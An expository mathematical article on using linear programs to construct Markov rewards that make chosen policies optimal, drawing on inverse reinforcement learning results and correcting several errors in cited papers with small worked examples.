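# Linear programs that construct a Markov reward making chosen policies optimal

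## Background: decision processes, rewards and linear programs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually somebody specifies the reward first, and the behaviour follows from it. The reverse problem is to determine whether some reward makes a given way of acting in an environment optimal, and to compute such a reward if one exists. When the environment has finitely many states and actions, linear programming (optimization under linear inequalities) does both, because the value of any fixed way of acting is a linear function of the reward.

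People look for a reward that makes given policies optimal either to explain behaviour or to produce it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take observed behaviour that they presume to be optimal and look for the reward behind it, either to pass the skill on to a machine or to learn what a natural system is optimizing. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviours she would accept and needs a reward that will lead a learning agent, Bob, to one of them. Ng and Russell's problem has too many solutions, since a large set of rewards explains the same behaviour, whereas Abel and colleagues prove that some sets of acceptable policies match no reward.

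### Environments, policies and values

An environment here is a finite Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of states, actions, a start state s0, probabilities P(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Delaying a reward by one step multiplies its value by γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

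Similarly, a Markov reward may depend on the current state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but never on earlier history. With the environment fixed, averaging over the possible next states turns any reward that depends on the next state s' into an equivalent state-action reward R(s,a), so we can use R(s,a) throughout without losing generality. A state-only reward R(s) is more restrictive because it must be the same for every action in a state. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on history partly because they make poor targets for learning, since the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

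A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state assigns one action to each state, so with k actions and n states there are kⁿ such policies. More general policies can randomize or depend on the past. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues prove in their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a single policy of the simpler, deterministic kind does at least as well as any of these from every starting state.

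Three quantities measure how good a policy π is under a reward R. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and only then follows π:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'), summed over next states s'.

The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is what the agent gains or loses by taking action a once in state s instead of following π. The advantage is zero if a is the action π takes in s.

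Abel and colleagues compare policies only by their start-state value V^π(s0). This also covers random starts, because one can add an initial state from which every action leads to the desired distribution over starting states.

The discounted visits ρ^π(s,a) are the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ:

ρ^π(s,a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

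The visits of any policy add up to 1/(1−γ). Now take the start-state value, which is a sum of rewards over time, and group its terms by where the agent was and what it did. The result is a dot product:

V^π(s0) = Σ ρ^π(s,a) R(s,a) = ρ^π · R, summed over all states and actions.

The policy and the environment determine ρ^π, which does not depend on R, so the value ρ^π · R is linear in the reward. The condition that π is at least as good as π' is therefore a single linear inequality in the unknown R, (ρ^π − ρ^π') · R ≥ 0, with known coefficients. The value is not linear in the policy, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others.

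Conventions for scaling the visits differ. Agarwal and colleagues multiply them by 1−γ, which changes only the units, so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution.

### Two small environments

Two examples show most of the possible cases. Both have two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. In Abel and colleagues' notation, π12 is the policy that takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, so the four policies are π11, π12, π21 and π22.

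In the *alternating environment* every action moves the agent to the other state. Whatever it does, the agent is in s0 at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/0.19 = 5.263 discounted visits to s0. The remaining 4.737 go to s1. The actions decide only which reward the agent collects on each visit. Suppose that a1 pays 1 in either state and a2 pays nothing:

| Policy | Reward per visit to s0 | Reward per visit to s1 | Start-state value |
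|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 1 | 1 | 5.263 + 4.737 = 10 |
| π12 | 1 | 0 | 5.263 |
| π21 | 0 | 1 | 4.737 |
| π22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy π12 earns more than π21 only because the agent reaches s0 first. A state-only reward could not distinguish the four policies, because each would earn 5.263 R(s0) + 4.737 R(s1).

In the *stay-or-switch environment*, a1 keeps the agent in its current state and a2 moves it to the other state. The policies now differ in how much time the agent spends in each state, and the discounted visits are as follows.

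| Policy | s0, stay | s0, switch | s1, stay | s1, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π21 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

The first two rows are identical because both policies stay in s0 forever. Their actions in s1 therefore don't affect their start-state values, and no reward can make those values differ.

### Comparing two policies

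Comparing policies through their visits means computing the visits of both. There is another way to write the difference, which needs the visits of one policy and the advantages of the other:

V^π'(s0) − V^π(s0) = Σ ρ^π'(s,a) A^π(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove this value-difference identity in a few lines (with values scaled by 1−γ). The proof starts with the sum of discounted rewards under π' and, at each time t, adds and subtracts γᵗ V^π(s_t), where s_t is the state at time t. Shifting the added terms by one step separates out V^π(s0) and leaves, for each t, γᵗ times the quantity R(s_t,a_t) + γ V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t). The expected value of that quantity, given the state and action, is the advantage A^π(s_t,a_t). Grouping the terms by state and action instead of by time then weights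 each advantage by the expected discounted visits to that state and action under π'.

The alternating environment, with the reward from the table and π = π12, provides a check of the identity. The values of π12 are 5.263 from s0 and 4.737 from s1. Taking a2 once in s0 yields 0 + 0.9 × 4.737 = 4.263, an advantage of −1. Taking a1 once in s1 yields 1 + 0.9 × 5.263 = 5.737, an advantage of +1. Since π21 always takes these two actions, the identity gives the difference between its value and that of π12 from s0 as 5.263 × (−1) + 4.737 × 1 = −0.526. This matches the difference computed directly from the values, 4.737 − 5.263 = −0.526.

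Swapping the two policies gives a mirrored version of the identity, with the visits of π, the advantages of π' and a minus sign. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses this version for fixed-length tasks and credits the identity to Howard (1960) as well as to Kakade and Langford.

If π is not optimal from s0, some policy π' has a higher value there, so the left side of the identity is positive. Since visits are never negative, at least one advantage A^π(s,a) on the right is also positive. Consider the policy that takes action a in that state s and otherwise follows π. Applying the identity from each starting state shows that this policy does no worse than π from any state and strictly better from s.

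So any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Mansour and Singh, 2013) states this as a well-known theorem, and also states that making several such changes at once, at most one per state, improves the policy. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, but a given policy has only 30 one-state changes. If none of the 30 has a positive advantage, the policy is optimal from every state.

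A policy can improve without any increase in its value at the start state s0. Mansour and Singh call one policy better than another when its value is no lower in any state and higher in at least one, which need not be s0. Take the stay-or-switch environment with a reward of 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for everything else. The policy π12 has value 0 in both states. The only single-state change that improves it is to stay in s1, which gives π11 and raises the value of s1 from 0 to 10. But π11 never leaves s0, so its start-state value is still 0. The other single-state change gives π22, whose start-state value is also 0. The start-state value rises to 9 only after a second change, switching in s0, which turns π11 into π21. A proof that changes the policy one state at a time therefore has to allow for ties at s0.

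### Linear programs and duality

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that maximize or minimize a linear expression while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. In reward construction, the unknowns are the rewards R(s,a), and each example above has four of them. For example, requiring π to beat π' by at least 1 adds the inequality (ρ^π − ρ^π') · R ≥ 1.

A choice of numbers that meets every constraint is feasible, and a program with no such choice is infeasible. A feasible program may still lack a best solution, because its objective can grow without limit. For example, suppose a program looks for the reward that maximizes the lead of π11 over π22 in the alternating environment. Doubling any reward that gives a positive lead doubles the lead, so the objective is unbounded. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible lead is 20, given by a reward of 1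 for a1 and −1 for a2.

The constraint requires π to beat π' by at least 1 because linear programs allow ≥ but not strict inequalities. If π only had to do at least as well as π', a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the constraint.

When a linear program is infeasible, duality provides a proof that doesn't depend on trusting the solver. If a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them so that the unknowns cancel and a false statement such as 0 ≥ 1 remains. These multipliers are a certificate of infeasibility. We can find them by solving another linear program and check them with arithmetic alone.

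For an example, look for a state-only reward in the stay-or-switch environment under which π22, the policy that always switches, beats both π11 and π21 by at least 1. From the table, π22 visits s0 5.263 times and s1 4.737 times. For π11 the figures are 10 and 0, and for π21 they are 1 and 9. The two demands are

4.737 × (R(s1) − R(s0)) ≥ 1 and 4.263 × (R(s0) − R(s1)) ≥ 1.

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.9 and adding the second cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≥ 1.9, so no such reward exists. Mixing the state visits of π11 and π21 in the same proportion, 0.9 to 1, gives exactly those of π22. Under any reward that depends only on the state, the value of π22 is therefore a weighted average of the other two values and cannot exceed both. A suitable reward does exist if it can depend on the action. For example, a reward of 1 for every switch gives π22 a value of 10, against 0 for π11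 and 1 for π21.

Duality also provides a way to prove that a solution is optimal. Every linear program has a dual, which is another linear program with a variable for each constraint of the original and a constraint for each variable. If one of the two maximizes, the other minimizes, and the value of any feasible solution to the minimizing program is an upper bound on the value of the maximizing one. If either has an optimum, so does the other, and their optimal values are equal. This property is called strong duality.

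Agarwal and colleagues set out such a pair for the ordinary planning problem, where the reward is known and the policy is not. One program chooses the visits ρ so as to maximize ρ · R. Its constraints are that no visit count is negative and that the flow balances: the visits to a state must equal γ times the flow into it from all states, plus 1 if the state is s0. Agarwal and colleagues state, without writing out a proof, that the solutions of these constraints are exactly the visits that some policy, possibly a randomized one, can produce. The dual program chooses a number V(s) for each state and makes V(s0) as small as possible, subject to

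V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state s and action a.

In the alternating environment with the reward from the table, V(s0) = V(s1) = 10 satisfies all four inequalities, since 10 ≥ 1 + 9 and 10 ≥ 0 + 9. Therefore, no policy can have a start-state value above 10. The policy π11 attains 10, so we can conclude that it is optimal without evaluating the other three policies.

To construct a reward, we keep these constraints but fix the policy's visits ρ and treat both R and V as unknowns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The policy is optimal under R exactly when some V satisfies the inequalities above and V(s0) equals ρ · R. The constraints never multiply R by V, so the problem is still a linear program.

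## Proofs about one policy: the inequalities that make it optimal

The feasible reward set of a policy contains every reward under which that policy is optimal in a given environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes this set for state-only rewards with inequalities about single actions, which avoids comparing the policy with every other policy. Later papers describe the set using discounted visits, an auxiliary value for each state, or a formula that generates every feasible reward. These descriptions agree if they all use the same requirement, either that the policy is optimal from s0 or that it is optimal from every state.

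### Ng and Russell's theorem for state-only rewards

Suppose that the policy takes a1 in every state. This is only a matter of naming, because we can relabel the actions in each state so that the policy's own action comes first. Let R and V be column vectors with one entry per state, and let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s contains the probabilities P(s'|s,a). The value of the policy satisfies V = R + γP_a1 V, and solving for V gives

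V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row s and column s' is the expected discounted number of visits to s' when the agent starts in s.

The policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage. Taking a once in state s and then returning to the policy yields R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_a V for s. Taking a1 yields R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_a1 V. Since a state-only reward is the same for both actions, R(s) cancels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves the theorem by this cancellation. What remains, if γ is above 0, is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem: the policy is optimal if and only if

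(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1,

where every entry of the vector on the left has to be at least zero. With n states and k actions, this makes n(k−1) linear inequalities in the n unknown rewards. Cevher (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another lecture, avoids the relabelling by replacing P_a1 with the transition matrix of whatever deterministic policy is under study.

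If all the entries for alternative actions are strictly positive, every alternative has a negative advantage. By the value-difference identity, a policy that takes one of them in some state has a lower value from that state than the original policy, so the original policy is the only one optimal from every state. If an entry is zero instead, the agent can switch to the alternative action in that state without changing any value, so a second policy is also optimal.

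In the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9, consider π21, the policy "go to s1 and stay". Its values are V(s1) = 10R(s1) and V(s0) = R(s0) + 9R(s1). In both states the policy's action leads to s1 and the alternative leads to s0, so both inequalities read V(s1) ≥ V(s0). The matrix formula gives the same result, with rows separated by semicolons:

[−1 1; −1 1] × [1 9; 0 10] = [−1 1; −1 1].

Each row of the product gives the inequality −R(s0) + R(s1) ≥ 0. The policy is optimal whenever R(s1) ≥ R(s0), and it is the only optimal policy when R(s1) > R(s0).

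For π11, "stay everywhere", the values are 10R(s0) and 10R(s1). Staying is best in s0 only if V(s0) ≥ V(s1), and in s1 only if V(s1) ≥ V(s0). Both hold only when R(s0) = R(s1), and under a constant reward all four policies tie, so no state-only reward makes "stay everywhere" strictly best. If the rewards differ, the agent gains by leaving the state with the lower reward, and a state-only reward cannot penalize the move itself. In the alternating environment, both actions have the same transition matrix, so every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and no state-only reward can distinguish the policies.

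### Comparing discounted visits

With a state-action reward, R(s,a) no longer cancels, but the comparison of values remains linear. A policy π is optimal from s0 exactly when

(ρ^π − ρ^π') · R ≥ 0 for every other deterministic policy π'.

Randomized policies need no inequalities of their own, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

For the stay-or-switch environment, let x0 and y0 be the rewards for staying and switching in s0, and let x1 and y1 be the same rewards in s1. The policy π21 switches once and then stays in s1, so its start-state value is y0 + 9x1. Comparing it with the two policies that stay in s0 gives

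y0 + 9x1 ≥ 10x0.

The comparison with π22, which always switches, is y0 + 9x1 ≥ 5.263y0 + 4.737y1. Multiplying by 19/9 and collecting terms turns this into

19x1 ≥ 9y0 + 10y1.

We get the same two inequalities by checking single actions. Staying in s0 for one step and then following π21 yields x0 + 0.9(y0 + 9x1), which must not exceed y0 + 9x1. Switching once in s1 and then following π21 yields y1 + 0.9(y0 + 9x1), which must not exceed 10x1. If the reward depends only on the state, both inequalities reduce to R(s1) ≥ R(s0), which agrees with the theorem.

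Comparing whole policies is practical only in small environments, since even 10 states and 4 actions allow more than a million of them.

### The dual form

Kim and colleagues avoid these comparisons with the linear program described earlier, which has an auxiliary value v(s) for each state. A reward R makes π optimal from s0 exactly when some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities,

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state s and action a,

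and the condition of zero duality gap, v(s0) = ρ^π · R. For 10 states and 4 actions, the whole description has 40 inequalities and one equation in 50 unknowns, of which 40 are rewards and 10 are auxiliary values.

To prove that the dual form is correct, suppose first that v satisfies the Bellman inequalities. We multiply each inequality by the visits ρ'(s,a) of any policy and add them up. Because the visits satisfy the flow balance, every auxiliary value except v(s0) cancels, which leaves v(s0) ≥ ρ' · R. So v(s0) is an upper bound on the start-state value of every policy, and if π attains the bound, no policy beats it. Conversely, suppose that π is optimal from s0, and let v(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from s. Then v satisfies the Bellman inequalities, and π attains the bound v(s0).

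Kim and colleagues obtain the same result from strong duality. Strong duality would normally also require that ρ^π satisfy the flow balance, but they can omit this condition because ρ^π contains the visits of an actual policy, which always satisfy it.

For π21 we can eliminate the auxiliary values. The zero-gap equation sets v(s0) = y0 + 9x1. The Bellman inequality for switching in s0 then gives v(s1) ≤ 10x1, and the one for staying in s1 gives v(s1) ≥ 10x1, so v(s1) = 10x1. Substituting these values into the remaining inequalities, for staying in s0 and switching in s1, again gives y0 + 9x1 ≥ 10x0 and 19x1 ≥ 9y0 + 10y1.

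The dual form also covers policies that are only approximately optimal. Kim and colleagues replace the equation with v(s0) − ρ^π · R ≤ ε (with values scaled by 1−γ), which describes all rewards under which π falls short of the optimum by at most ε. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also covers experts whose shortfall lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The linear program can't enforce a positive lower limit, because adding the same positive constant to every v(s) preserves the Bellman inequalities and increases v(s0) − ρ^π · R, so the limit would exclude no rewards.

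No other linear program could describe the rewards with a shortfall of at least L either, since these rewards need not form a convex set. For example, π22 in the stay-or-switch environment falls short by 4.737 if only s0 gives a reward of 1, and by 4.263 if only s1 does. The average of the two rewards is 0.5 in each state, and π22 is optimal under this constant reward. With L = 4, both rewards would therefore be feasible but their average would not.

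### The explicit form

Each Bellman inequality has some slack, the amount by which its left side exceeds its right side. If we write ζ(s,a) for the slack and solve for the reward, we get

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − ζ(s,a), with ζ(s,a) ≥ 0.

Multiplying the slacks by the visits of π and adding them up gives the duality gap:

v(s0) − ρ^π · R = Σ ρ^π(s,a) ζ(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

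No term in this sum is negative, so the gap is zero exactly when ζ is zero on every state-action pair that π visits.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, use this formula to describe the feasible set when the policy must be optimal from every state. They require ζ to be zero on every action the policy takes, including in states it never reaches from s0. Then v satisfies the equation for the policy's value, so v = V^π. The action value is Q^π(s,a) = V^π(s) − ζ(s,a), so −ζ(s,a) is the advantage. Any V, combined with any non-negative ζ that is zero on the policy's actions, produces a feasible reward, and every feasible reward arises in this way.

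Suppose, as in Ng and Russell's theorem, that R depends only on the state. Since ζ is zero for a1, the formula becomes R = V − γP_a1 V, which gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R. For any other action a, the slack ζ is γ(P_a1 − P_a)V. Requiring it to be non-negative gives the inequality in the theorem.

A numerical check for π21 uses V(s0) = 9, V(s1) = 10, and slacks of 0.9 for staying in s0 and 1.9 for switching in s1. The formula gives x0 = 9 − 8.1 − 0.9 = 0, y0 = 9 − 9 = 0, x1 = 10 − 9 = 1 and y1 = 10 − 8.1 − 1.9 = 0. This reward is 1 for staying in s1 and 0 otherwise.

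*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the formula to undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the values and rewards carry an index h for the step. The paper's lemma has a plus sign before the next-state term, which should be a minus sign. By definition, Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s'), so solving for the reward means subtracting the sum. The proof has the correct minus sign in one line and a plus sign in the next.

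A two-step task in the stay-or-switch environment shows that the sign matters. Suppose the expert always stays, all slacks are zero, V_1 = 0 in both states, V_2(s0) = 0 and V_2(s1) = 1. In the second step, the agent earns 0 in s0 and 1 in s1. With the plus sign, switching from s0 in the first step earns 1 in each step, for a total of 2. Staying earns 0 in total, so the expert's policy is not optimal, although the lemma as printed counts this reward as feasible. With the minus sign, switching earns −1 and then 1, which ties with staying.

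*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) restates the lemma with the minus sign. The slip does not affect the next-state term in the error bound that Lindner and colleagues derive from the lemma, because the bound takes the absolute value of that term.

The explicit form has two free parts, one in V and one in ζ. The V part is potential shaping with potential −V. It shifts every policy's start-state value by the same amount, V(s0), so it does not change how policies rank. The ζ part contains the penalties for departing from the policy. Every feasible reward is therefore a shaped version of a reward that is zero on the policy's actions and zero or negative on all others.

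### The feasible set as a cone

The visits ρ^π of a policy are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The points of all policies, including randomized ones, fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy is optimal from s0 when its point lies as far in that direction as any point of the polytope. The directions that make π optimal form the normal cone of the polytope at π's point. Kim and colleagues identify the feasible set with this cone, except that they also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one.

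The set is a cone because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward. It is convex because the sum of two feasible rewards is also feasible. Cevher states that a reward remains feasible after shaping and after multiplication by any nonzero α, but the condition should be α > 0 because a negative α reverses every comparison.

With state-only rewards in the stay-or-switch environment, each policy is a point in two dimensions, given by its visits to s0 and s1. Policies π11 and π12 are both at (10, 0), π21 is at (1, 9), and π22 is at (5.263, 4.737), on the line between the other two points. Policy π21 is optimal whenever R(s1) ≥ R(s0), which covers half of the plane of rewards. Policy π22 is optimal only when R(s0) = R(s1), where the reward vector is at right angles to the line and all the policies tie.

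In the full space, some reward directions also give every point of the polytope the same return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that the visit counts of all policies lie in a flat subspace of n(k−1) dimensions, within the nk-dimensional space of state-action pairs. The n missing dimensions correspond to potential shaping, with one free number V(s) for each state. They include constant rewards, since setting V(s) = c/(1−γ) in every state gives every action a reward of c.

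For a deterministic policy, the explicit form therefore uses n unrestricted numbers and n(k−1) non-negative ones to describe the rewards that are feasible from every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, these are 10 values and 30 penalties, one penalty for each way to change the policy's action in a single state. If all 30 penalties are positive, the policy stays optimal under any small enough change to the reward.

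### A reward for any policy

Under state-action rewards, the feasible set of a deterministic policy always contains a reward that makes the policy's action in each state strictly better than every other action. For any policy π in any environment, Skalse and colleagues construct a reward that makes π optimal by assigning 0 to every action that π takes with positive probability and −1 to every other action. The return of π is 0 from every state, and no policy can do better because no reward is positive. In the explicit form, this reward corresponds to V = 0, with ζ = 1 on the actions that π never takes. The construction builds on one by Leike and colleagues (2018), who used rewards that depend on history.

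If π is deterministic, another policy loses exactly the expected discounted number of times it departs from π. An example is π11, "stay everywhere", which no state-only reward could make strictly best. Under the new reward, π11 has value 0 from the start state s0. The policy π21 departs from it once and gets −1, while π22 departs at every step and gets −10. The policy π12 also gets 0 from s0 because it never reaches s1, but its value from s1 is −1. Skalse and colleagues state that a deterministic π is the only optimal policy under this reward. This is true if a policy must be optimal from every state, but from a fixed start, any policy that matches π in every state it reaches is also optimal.

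The construction shows that a reward making π optimal exists, but this reward only restates the policy. It doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so π stays optimal even if the actions' effects change. Metelli and colleagues warn more generally that two rewards which explain the same policy in one environment can lead to different policies in another. For example, both the 0/−1 reward for π21 and a reward of 1 in s1 make π21 the only optimal policy in the stay-or-switch environment. If the two actions swap effects, so that a1 moves the agent and a2 keeps it in place, the reward of 1 in s1 makes π12 optimal, which still takes the agent to s1. The 0/−1 reward still makes π21 optimal, which now keeps the agent in s0 forever.

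A policy that randomizes in a state it reaches can be optimal, but it cannot be the only optimal policy. Suppose it takes a1 with probability p and a2 with probability 1−p in state s. Its value there is the weighted average p Q(s,a1) + (1−p) Q(s,a2). If the policy is optimal, neither action value can exceed this average, so both must equal it. Always taking a1 in s, or always taking a2, is then just as good. Geometrically, the policy's point lies between other points of the polytope, so it cannot be the unique maximum in any direction.

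Metelli and colleagues claim that the expert's policy is uniquely optimal when the advantage inequalities are strict for all unused actions. Lindner and colleagues repeat the claim, but it fails for stochastic experts, which both papers allow. Strict inequalities rule out only the unused actions, so every policy that chooses among the expert's actions remains optimal. For the same reason, the feasible set depends on which actions a policy takes but not on how often it takes them. A policy that stays with probability 0.99 in each state has the same feasible set as one that stays with probability 0.5. The 0/−1 construction gives both a reward of zero everywhere, because both use every action.

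### Optimal from the start or from every state

From s0, π11 and π12 have the same visits, so neither the comparison of visits nor the dual form can distinguish them. Ng and Russell's theorem does distinguish them, because it requires the policy's action to be best in every state. For state-only rewards in the stay-or-switch environment, the two requirements lead to these conditions:

| Policy | Optimal from s0 | Optimal from both states |
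|---|---|---|
| π11 | R(s0) ≥ R(s1) | R(s0) = R(s1) |
| π12 | R(s0) ≥ R(s1) | R(s0) ≥ R(s1) |
| π21 | R(s1) ≥ R(s0) | R(s1) ≥ R(s0) |
| π22 | R(s0) = R(s1) | R(s0) = R(s1) |

The conditions for optimality from s0 and optimality from every state differ only for π11. If s0 has the higher reward, staying in s0 is optimal, but an agent in s1 should leave. Both π21 and π22 visit both states from s0, so a mistake in either state would lower their start-state value. The two kinds of optimality coincide for any policy that reaches every state from s0. Otherwise, optimality from every state is the stricter requirement, so its feasible set is a subset of the feasible set for optimality from s0.

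Optimality from s0 doesn't constrain the policy's actions in states it never reaches. It still limits the rewards there, because a detour through those states must not give a higher return than following the policy. For "stay everywhere", suppose x0 = 1 and y0 = y1 = 0, which leaves only x1, the reward for staying in s1, to choose. Optimality from s0 requires 10 ≥ 9x1, or x1 ≤ 1.11, so x1 can be arbitrarily negative. Optimality from both states also requires staying in s1 to be at least as good as returning to s0, so 10x1 ≥ 9. Then x1 must lie between 0.9 and 1.11.

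Lazzati and colleagues call a reward feasible if the expert's policy maximizes value from the start state s0, and note that earlier definitions required knowing the expert's policy in every state. An observer who watches an expert start from s0 never sees what it would do in states it doesn't reach, so the observer has no basis for imposing the extra inequalities at those states. A designer may want to impose them, because an agent trained on a reward that is feasible only from s0 may depart from the intended policy if something pushes it off its usual path.

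The dual form can also express the stricter requirement that the policy be optimal from every state. The agent now starts in each of the n states with probability 1/n, instead of always starting in s0. ρ^π is computed for this random start, and the average of v over all states replaces v(s0) in the zero-gap equation. Every state then has positive visits, so the slack must be zero on every action the policy takes. The linear program therefore describes exactly the rewards that meet the stricter requirement, with no additional constraints or unknowns.

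## Proofs about sets of policies: which sets a reward can single out

A designer may accept any of several policies. Abel and colleagues define a set of acceptable policies (SOAP) as a non-empty set of deterministic policies, with every deterministic policy outside it unacceptable. A single policy always has a state-action reward that makes it the only policy optimal from every state. A set of several policies may have no suitable reward, because a reward that makes two policies optimal can also make others optimal.

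### Equal and range realization

A reward can realize a set of policies in two ways. Under equal realization, all acceptable policies are optimal from s0 and all others are worse. Under range realization, the acceptable policies may differ in start-state value, but each must have a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Any reward that satisfies equal realization also satisfies range realization.

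In the alternating environment, where every action moves the agent to the other state, neither is possible for the set {π12, π21}. These two policies take a1 in exactly one of the two states, so Abel and colleagues compare the set to the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"). The discounted visits at γ = 0.9 explain the failure:

| Policy | s0, a1 | s0, a2 | s1, a1 | s1, a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
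| π12 | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| π21 | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| π11 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

The first two rows add up to the same totals as the last two, so ρ12 + ρ21 = ρ11 + ρ22. Taking the dot product with any reward gives

V12 + V21 = V11 + V22,

where V12 is short for the start-state value of π12. If π12 and π21 each beat both of the other policies, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can do this.

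Adding π11 to the set makes range realization possible, because the earlier reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives all three policies a higher value than π22. Equal realization still fails. If the three acceptable policies all had the value v, the equation above would give π22 the value v + v − v = v, so the unacceptable policy would be optimal too. Abel and colleagues use this set to prove that some sets are range-realizable but not equal-realizable.

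### Algorithm 1

To decide whether a set has an equal realization, Abel and colleagues give a procedure, Algorithm 1, which builds and solves one linear program. The inputs are the environment and the list of acceptable policies. The unknowns are the rewards, which they collect in a vector X, and a margin ε. The fourteen lines do the following:

- Line 1 collects the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
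- Lines 2 to 5 compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy, starting from s0.
- Lines 6 to 8 require all acceptable policies to have the same value as the first one on the list: ρ_first · X = ρ_i · X.
- Lines 9 to 11 require the first acceptable policy to beat each fringe policy by at least ε: ρ_fringe · X + ε ≤ ρ_first · X.
- Line 12 maximizes ε under these constraints.
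- Lines 13 and 14 return the reward if the largest ε is positive, and otherwise report that none exists.

The printed program lacks the bound on the rewards that ε needs to have a maximum, such as a range from −1 to 1.

For the set {π11, π12} in the alternating environment, the fringe is {π21, π22}. The equality constraint makes the two actions in s1 equally rewarding, so both inequalities become 5.263 × (R(s0,a1) − R(s0,a2)) ≥ ε. The best bounded reward assigns 1 to a1 and −1 to a2 in s0, with a margin of 10.526.

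For the XOR set, the fringe is {π11, π22}. The values of both fringe policies must be at least ε below v, the common value of π12 and π21, so V11 + V22 ≤ 2v − 2ε. But V11 + V22 equals 2v, so ε cannot exceed zero, and the algorithm correctly outputs that no suitable reward exists.

For range realization, the program drops the equality constraints and compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. Adding an unknown c shortens the list of constraints, because each acceptable policy then only needs a value of at least c + ε, and each fringe policy a value of at most c.

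The appendix bounds the size of the fringe by |A| times the number of acceptable policies, where |A| is the number of actions. This is too low, because each policy has |S|(|A|−1) neighbours that differ from it in one state, where |S| is the number of states. The correct bound is |S|(|A|−1) times the number of acceptable policies, which still grows only in proportion to that number. With 10 states and 4 actions, a single acceptable policy has a fringe of 30, but the appendix's bound is 4.

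### Why beating the fringe is enough

The proof uses the earlier result that changing a policy's action in a single state can improve the policy unless it is already optimal from every state. Since there are finitely many policies, repeating such improvements always ends at a policy that is optimal from every state.

Suppose first that some reward realizes the set, in either sense. Improving steps from an acceptable policy never lower the start-state value, so they lead only to acceptable policies. They end at an acceptable policy that is optimal from every state. Two acceptable policies may lead to different endpoints, but we can turn one endpoint into the other by changing the action in one state at a time. Every policy along the way takes only optimal actions, so it is also optimal and acceptable. The set is therefore connected, meaning that one-state changes lead from any acceptable policy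 to any other without leaving the set.

Connectedness alone rules out the XOR set in every environment with two states and two actions, because π12 and π21 differ in both states. This confirms a claim that Abel and colleagues make with little argument, that changing the transition function or the discount factor would not help. Connectedness also rules out the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because any two of the four policies it accepts (always left, right, up or down) differ in every state.

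Now suppose that a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher start-state value than every fringe policy. Improving steps that start from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy whose start-state value is at least that of the acceptable policy just before it. The steps therefore end at an acceptable policy that is optimal from every state. We can reach any other policy that is optimal from every state from this one by one-state changes that keep all values the same. These changes cannot leave the set either, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy with a lower start-state value. So every policy that is optimal from every state is acceptable.

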